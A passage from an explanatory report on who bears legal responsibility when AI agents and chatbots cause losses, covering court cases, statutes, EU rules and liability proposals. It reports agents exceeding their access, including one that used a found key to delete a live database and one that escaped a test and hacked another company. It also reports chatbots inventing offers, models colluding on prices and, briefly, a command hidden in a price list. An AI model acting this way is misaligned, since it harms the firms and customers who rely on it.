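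This answer works less well when nobody assembled the whole chain, for example when the furniture maker's agent deals with a supplier's agent that consults a third. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers and is hard to attribute clearly. It argues that current systems lack foundations for accountability, such as verifiable identity. If the furniture maker cannot establish whose agent sent the damaging offer, it cannot start to work out who was careless.

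Contracts often assign responsibility in the developer's favour. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service and found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intention, so users are responsible for the output however much the agent did by itself. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides duties between the agent and the end user. The agent, which represents its designer's intentions, must reject bad advice from the language model and false results from its tools, while the end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the service.

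*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) instead proposes recording each step and using the record to calculate each party's share of responsibility. In its example, an agent carries out a task on websites, and the user's share is negligible unless the user had authorised the action or been warned of the risk. Such a record could help an investigator find which agent first wrote 1,000 instead of 400, but it would not show whether anyone ought to have checked the number. People would still have to argue about that, because it depends on what each party had promised and could reasonably have known.

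### What the expert panel disagreed about

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked an international panel whether responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. According to SmarterArticles, 72% of the 29 experts who responded agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed to some degree and 10% were neutral.

Most of the majority's reasons were about how describing agents as decision makers can give people an excuse to avoid responsibility. Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a fiction that allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that the more we talk as if agents decide, the more easily firms and governments can avoid responsibility. Mozilla president Mark Surman pointed out that people build agents, companies deploy them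 and someone profits from their decisions.

On the other side, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University held that such governance does not necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not treat agents as autonomous in high-stakes decisions but thought doing so might be fine elsewhere. Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, objects that most rules require scrutiny of the algorithm but not of the person overseeing it, and wants both to meet the same standards. The experiments in which reviewers missed most of the hidden faults in an agent's code give his objection some support.

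Part of the disagreement is probably about what it means to treat an agent as an autonomous decision maker. A firm can do this by expecting the agent to act without approval and limiting it accordingly, which is prudent, or by letting the agent take the blame, which Shah and Chesterman fear. An expert who had the first meaning in mind could disagree with the statement and still accept everything Shah said. Only a few invited people voted, and some of them work for companies that sell or use AI, so their reasons deserve more weight than the percentage.

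The panel's organisers recommended naming a person accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers and the enterprise that deploys it. SmarterArticles sees a tension here, because a firm can name someone much more easily than it can share responsibility fairly, and the person named may become the next crumple zone, blamed for an outcome they had little control over. The tension eases if the firm names someone who could have changed the outcome. Lee and colleagues propose that organisations settle before deployment where the AI will stand in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its output and what those workers will need. For the plywood agent, the firm should name the director who chose it and set its limits. The buyer would answer only for how carefully they read the log, and only if the firm had given them time to read it.

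## Who the law holds responsible for a model's decision

When a model's decision costs an outsider money, courts usually look first to the deployer. They often don't need to decide who deserves blame, because a firm must pay what it owes under a contract however careful it was. For example, a furniture maker can choose which director is responsible for its AI purchasing agent, but it still has to pay the supplier.

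### The deployer answers first

The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page with the rule that nobody could claim after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund on Moffatt's two tickets, and Moffatt went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

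In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the airline was treating part of its website as a separate legal entity. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

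The decision is persuasive but settles less than people often suggest. Other courts need not follow a small-claims tribunal, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, so an airline with records of thorough testing might have done better. Air Canada also relied on contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have worked.

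A German appeal court has since reached a similar result, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A chatbot on a beauty-treatment company's website told visitors that the company's two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer organisation sued, saying this was false. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, held the doctors responsible as managing directors and banned the claims, though it allowed an appeal. DLA Piper thinks courts may in effect be imposing strict liability, which applies even when no one was careless, though the Canadian decision does not go that far.

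In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). Firms should therefore not rely too much on a warning under the chat window. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), regulators and insurers are also making businesses bear the cost of answers their chatbots invent.

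To hold a firm to its model's offer, an outsider still needs a good reason to believe the offer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a business, described in a Reddit post, whose chatbot made up an 80% discount, after which a customer ordered goods for more than 8,000 pounds. The article applies the rule of apparent authority, which binds a firm if its own conduct makes an outsider reasonably think that its representative can make the deal. It concludes that a business should stand behind what its chatbot tells people. That seems right for a 10% discount, but a customer who gets 80% off, like the journalists who persuaded Anthropic's shop agent to hand over a PlayStation, would find it harder to claim they thought the offer was genuine.

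### Contracts that a program makes

A software purchasing agent can bind its firm even if no employee saw the order. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. Under it, two programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. Federal law also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the party it binds. The reasoning is that a firm expresses its intention when it starts the program.

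The drafters were thinking of much simpler software, such as a program that reorders stock when it falls below a fixed level. Mondaq's *Contracting by agent* discusses how much of a purchase still reflects the user's assent when the agent had discretion over it. An owner who tells an agent to keep the workshop stocked with plywood has not clearly agreed to a three-year contract. A court would probably enforce the contract anyway if the supplier had no reason to suspect a limit on the agent's authority, because the owner connected the agent to the ordering system.

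It may also be unclear whether a seller's terms apply when an agent makes the purchase. In Britain, terms apply only if the seller brings them sufficiently to the buyer's attention before the sale, as Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) explains, but an agent may accept them without ever showing them to the user. FBT Gibbons' *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction* lists other unsettled questions, including how much power users give an agent when they click "connect your account".

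A firm can sometimes escape a contract it made by mistake, but usually only if the other side knew about the mistake. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a currency exchange in Singapore, led trading programs to swap ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2, which had gained from them, sued. Because no person had watched the trades happen, Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer of B2C2's software had known. In 2020 it found that the programmer had not known of any mistake and ruled for B2C2.

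This test suits a program that follows fixed rules, because its programmer must have thought about the price. But whoever sets up a language model to sell plywood may never have thought about a 4,000-sheet order. The test would then nearly always leave the loss with the firm whose agent made the mistake.

Retailers can also use their contract terms to shift losses from a model's mistakes to customers. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that since March Target has treated every order by its Gemini-powered assistant as authorised by the customer, even when the assistant gets it wrong. As the deployer, Target has passed the cost of its own tool's errors on to its customers. Such a term would protect a retailer less in the European Union, where consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days and courts can strike out unfair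 terms.

### The defence that California abolished

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault.

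The law firm Baker Botts connects the statute with the line attributed to IBM in 1979. If a computer cannot be accountable, the people who built or used it must be. Baker Botts calls the ban narrow, and it may change few results. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* notes that state law already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The statute may help victims mainly by saving them the money they would have spent disputing a bad argument. Labour unions supported the bill, while the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

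Defendants could still argue that another company was at fault. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April, a coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the live database. If a rental business sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS could not blame the agent, but it could blame Cursor or Anthropic. They could answer that PocketOS had left the key where the agent would find it.

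The statute also does not help a victim when everyone was careful. Negligence law compensates only for carelessness, and Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether that law is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk from agents. This is the legal counterpart of the narrow gap that philosophers worry about. Legislators can close it more easily than philosophers can, by making the deployer compensate the victim even if nobody was to blame.

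### Agents in court in 2026

The most detailed American ruling on an agent concerns Perplexity's browser, Comet, whose assistant can buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and in March 2026 won an order that kept the assistant out of its customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August.

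The statute applies to whoever accesses a computer without permission. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On this view, the user accessed Amazon's site. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

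The ruling depended partly on how the software works. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. An agent that browses entirely from the developer's servers might lead to the opposite ruling. The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

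The judges expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions under other laws. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and if those terms forbid sending an agent, a shopper who does so may be the one in breach of contract.

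Another case shows how a developer can become directly liable. Workday sells software that screens job applicants for employers. According to Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a court let discrimination claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' legal agent (a party who acts for another). The court did not decide whether the software discriminated. But a company that takes over part of an employer's hiring may share the employer's duties.

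A California lawsuit is testing how far a developer is responsible for agents it runs itself. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued on 16 November, calling OpenAI's practices a public nuisance. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards. Because OpenAI both built and ran the agent, the case may do little to clarify who is responsible when a customer runs one.

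### Directors and the models they consult

Section 141(b) of Delaware's company law, which governs most of the largest American companies, requires every director to be a natural person. A Delaware corporation therefore could not give an AI system a vote on its board, as the Kazakh fund Samruk-Kazyna did. Britain requires at least one director to be a natural person, and Albania's constitution has a similar rule for its cabinet.

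A Delaware board may consult a model, but its members have to inform themselves before they decide. In 1985 the state's supreme court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a 20-minute presentation, without reading the agreement. Directors who approved a merger because a model recommended it, without examining the reasons, would be in much the same position.

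Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. A model does not clearly belong to any of these groups. A director would be safer relying on a finance chief who had tested the model's forecast and could answer questions about it.

Directors also have to monitor the company's main risks. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, shareholders sued its directors, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. If a firm's agent can sign a ruinous contract, the board probably needs regular reports on what the agent is allowed to spend and what has gone wrong.

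Directors rarely pay for failures like these personally. Delaware lets companies waive damages for directors' carelessness, and most large companies do. Shareholders then have to prove something worse, such as deliberately ignoring warnings, so they usually bear the loss from a badly supervised agent themselves.

### Automated refusals

When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person has no contract to enforce and may never learn that software was involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Firms can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the firm must let the person reach a human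 reviewer, give their view and contest the result.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click on every refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank decided. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

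In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court gave more weight to real authority than to formal authority. A model at the first two levels of delegation, which only informs or recommends, may therefore count in law as making the decision. It remains unclear how heavily the bank has to rely on the model for this to apply. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is surely covered, but one that overrules the score in a third of cases might not be.

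In 2025 the same court considered the case of a woman whom an Austrian mobile operator had refused a contract worth 10 euros a month because of her credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. A lender that used a language model would have to show that its explanation was true as well as understandable.

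These rights belong to individuals. A furniture company that a supplier's model refuses to sell to on credit cannot use Article 22 at all.

### What the EU will require of supervisors

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers and deployers before anything goes wrong. For uses it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that a supervisor can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

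| Use of a model | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants or deciding on a dismissal | Yes |
| Scoring a private person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Setting a person's premium for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits | Yes |
| Detecting payment fraud | No |
| Setting furniture prices or ordering plywood | No |
| Scoring companies' bids for a public contract | Generally no |

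The high-risk list is based on the danger to individuals' rights, regardless of how much money is involved. It includes a model that sorts applications for one weekend job in a café, but not one that could bankrupt a firm with 25 employees by signing a supply contract. The list's exact scope is still unsettled. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

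None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments also added new prohibited practices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

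Once the duties apply, a firm that breaches them can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine goes to the state, so a rejected applicant who wants compensation will still have to sue under other laws, perhaps using the breach as evidence of carelessness. It is also easier for a firm to document that it has appointed a competent supervisor than to find one, since in experiments even qualified people missed many of a machine's errors.

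Colorado was the first American state to pass a comprehensive law of this kind, in May 2024. The law covers systems that play a substantial part in decisions on jobs, loans, insurance, housing and similar matters. It requires deployers to assess the risk of discrimination, explain refusals and offer an appeal. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Like the European rules, it does not cover ordinary pricing and purchasing.

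Legislators postponed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. The federal government criticised the law in December 2025, and the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block its enforcement. Both backers and opponents of the law wanted further changes, so a firm should check for amendments before relying on the 2024 text.

### How much of the loss reaches the developer

Under Europe's new Product Liability Directive, a deployer that has paid for a model's mistake can in some cases make the developer share the cost. The directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A developer has to pay for harm from a defect even if it was not careless, and it stays responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively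 difficult.

But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. If a model at the kitchen firm specifies brackets that are too weak and a cupboard falls on a customer, the customer can claim from the firm as the manufacturer, and possibly from the model's developer too. If the model instead orders ten times too many brackets, nobody has a claim under the directive. Most bad economic decisions cause only financial losses, so the directive will seldom apply to them, even though it seems to be the law most relevant to developers.

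A second, broader proposal was the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's breach of duty had led to the AI's harmful output, which a victim can rarely prove without access to the system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims now depend on each country's law, and a small firm that suspects a faulty update may have to prove it with evidence that only the developer holds.

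For losses between businesses, the contract usually matters most. Software companies commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid in the past 12 months. A furniture maker that pays 200 euros a month for its agent could recover at most 2,400 euros, whatever the agent did. Competition Policy International quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz as saying that such terms do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a party that designed or controlled the agent. The furniture maker will probably have to accept the standard limit, though a large bank can negotiate a higher one.

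These caps weaken the economic case for liability, since a developer whose model fails a small customer pays at most a year's fees. The developer may still lose the customer, and it will sell less if it gets a bad reputation.

### Prices set by algorithms

Competition law forbids sellers to agree on a price, whatever technology they use. In 2023 guidelines, the European Commission compared a pricing algorithm to an employee working under the firm's direction, so a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software. Real owners could therefore probably have been fined if their models had fixed a minimum price as those in the vending-machine simulation did, even if the owners had known nothing about the price-fixing.

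It is much harder to act against models that keep prices high without communicating, as GPT-4 did in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Adapting sensibly to a rival's public prices is generally legal, and a judge cannot easily order a seller to ignore them. Regulators have so far concentrated on software that many rivals use. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose program recommended rents to competing landlords using their private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents.

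Some states have gone further. New York bans landlords from using software that coordinates rents. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring others into adopting the algorithm's prices. Neither law clearly covers two shops that each instruct their own copy of the same model to maximise profit. A rule against prices above the competitive level would cover them, but a regulator would first have to prove what the competitive price should have been, which is easy in a laboratory but very hard in a real market.

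### Proposals to go further

Some lawyers would make the agent itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. A company is already a legal person without a mind, and an agent could likewise hold money to pay for its mistakes. The main objection is that owners could use such an agent to avoid liability. A firm could assign its riskiest decisions to an agent that holds 1,000 euros, keep the profits and leave the victims to divide that sum. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018.

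A more modest proposal is to register agents, so that anyone who deals with one can find out who deployed it. This would help the furniture maker that cannot tell whose agent sent it a damaging offer. But dishonest operators would be the least likely to register. A register would also show only whom to sue, not whether that party did anything wrong.

Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would ensure that victims receive money even if the deployer is bankrupt. Car insurance works because accidents hardly ever affect thousands of policyholders at once, but one faulty model update can. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing 36,000 euros. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about 3.6 million euros in a typical year. If every loss comes from the same rare update, it pays nothing in most years and 360 million euros in about one year in a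 hundred.

A 2026 proposal from Harvard bases liability for AI agents on old rules for animals, which also act on their own without being legal persons. Under the traditional English rule, the keeper of a wild animal such as a tiger paid for any harm it did, however careful the keeper had been. A dog's keeper who was not at fault paid only if they already knew that particular dog was dangerous. By analogy, a deployer who was not at fault might still have to pay for harm done by an agent with wide powers, but for harm done by a more limited agent only if it had already shown a harmful habit.

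The analogy with dogs handles the case in which everyone was careful. Its main weakness is that an agent can change suddenly in a way a dog can't. A developer can change thousands of firms' agents with one update, so a year of good behaviour is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave than of how a dog will, and the deployer, who stands in the keeper's place, may not be the party who could have prevented the harm. The rule for dogs would also reward deployers for not reading their agents' logs, unless it covered what they should have known.

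### One bad order, rule by rule

Suppose the furniture maker's agent orders 4,000 sheets of plywood at 30 euros each when the workshop needs 400. The agent sends the order itself, the owner has set no limit, and the supplier delivers the sheets and demands 120,000 euros. The firm keeps 400 sheets and resells the other 3,600 for 20 euros each, so it loses 36,000 euros. No single country has all the rules below, but each can be applied to this order.

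| Rule | Who bears the 36,000 euros |
|---|---|
| Electronic-agent rules | The furniture maker, because the agent's order binds it |
| Law of mistake | The supplier, if it knew that the quantity was an error; otherwise the furniture maker |
| California's AB 316 | No change, though neither the firm nor the developer may plead that the agent acted alone |
| Contract with the developer | The developer pays up to 2,400 euros if it broke a promise; the furniture maker bears the rest |
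| EU Product Liability Directive | The furniture maker, because the directive does not cover a firm's financial loss |
| GDPR and AI Act | The furniture maker, because neither law protects a firm that buys too much plywood |
| Delaware directors' duties | The owners; the directors pay only if they did something like knowingly ignoring the danger |
| Legal personhood (proposed) | The agent's own fund until it is empty, then the supplier |
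| Registration (proposed) | The furniture maker, whom the supplier can now identify more easily |
| Compulsory insurance (proposed) | The furniture maker, unless the policy covers its own losses as well as harm to others |
| Animal rule (proposed) | The furniture maker, because the loss is its own and the rule protects outsiders |

Small changes to the facts would affect who bears the loss or how easily the furniture maker could dispute it. If the supplier had hidden a command to the agent in its price list, the furniture maker could probably cancel the order for fraud. If the buyer had approved the order with a click, at the third level of delegation, the firm would still owe 120,000 euros but would find it harder to argue that it never agreed. Under EU law, a household that ordered too much plywood online could return it within 14 days, but a business has no such right.

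The buyer who was supposed to read the log will probably not have to pay for the plywood, because in many countries an employer can recover little or nothing from an employee for an ordinary mistake at work. The employer may still be able to discipline the buyer.
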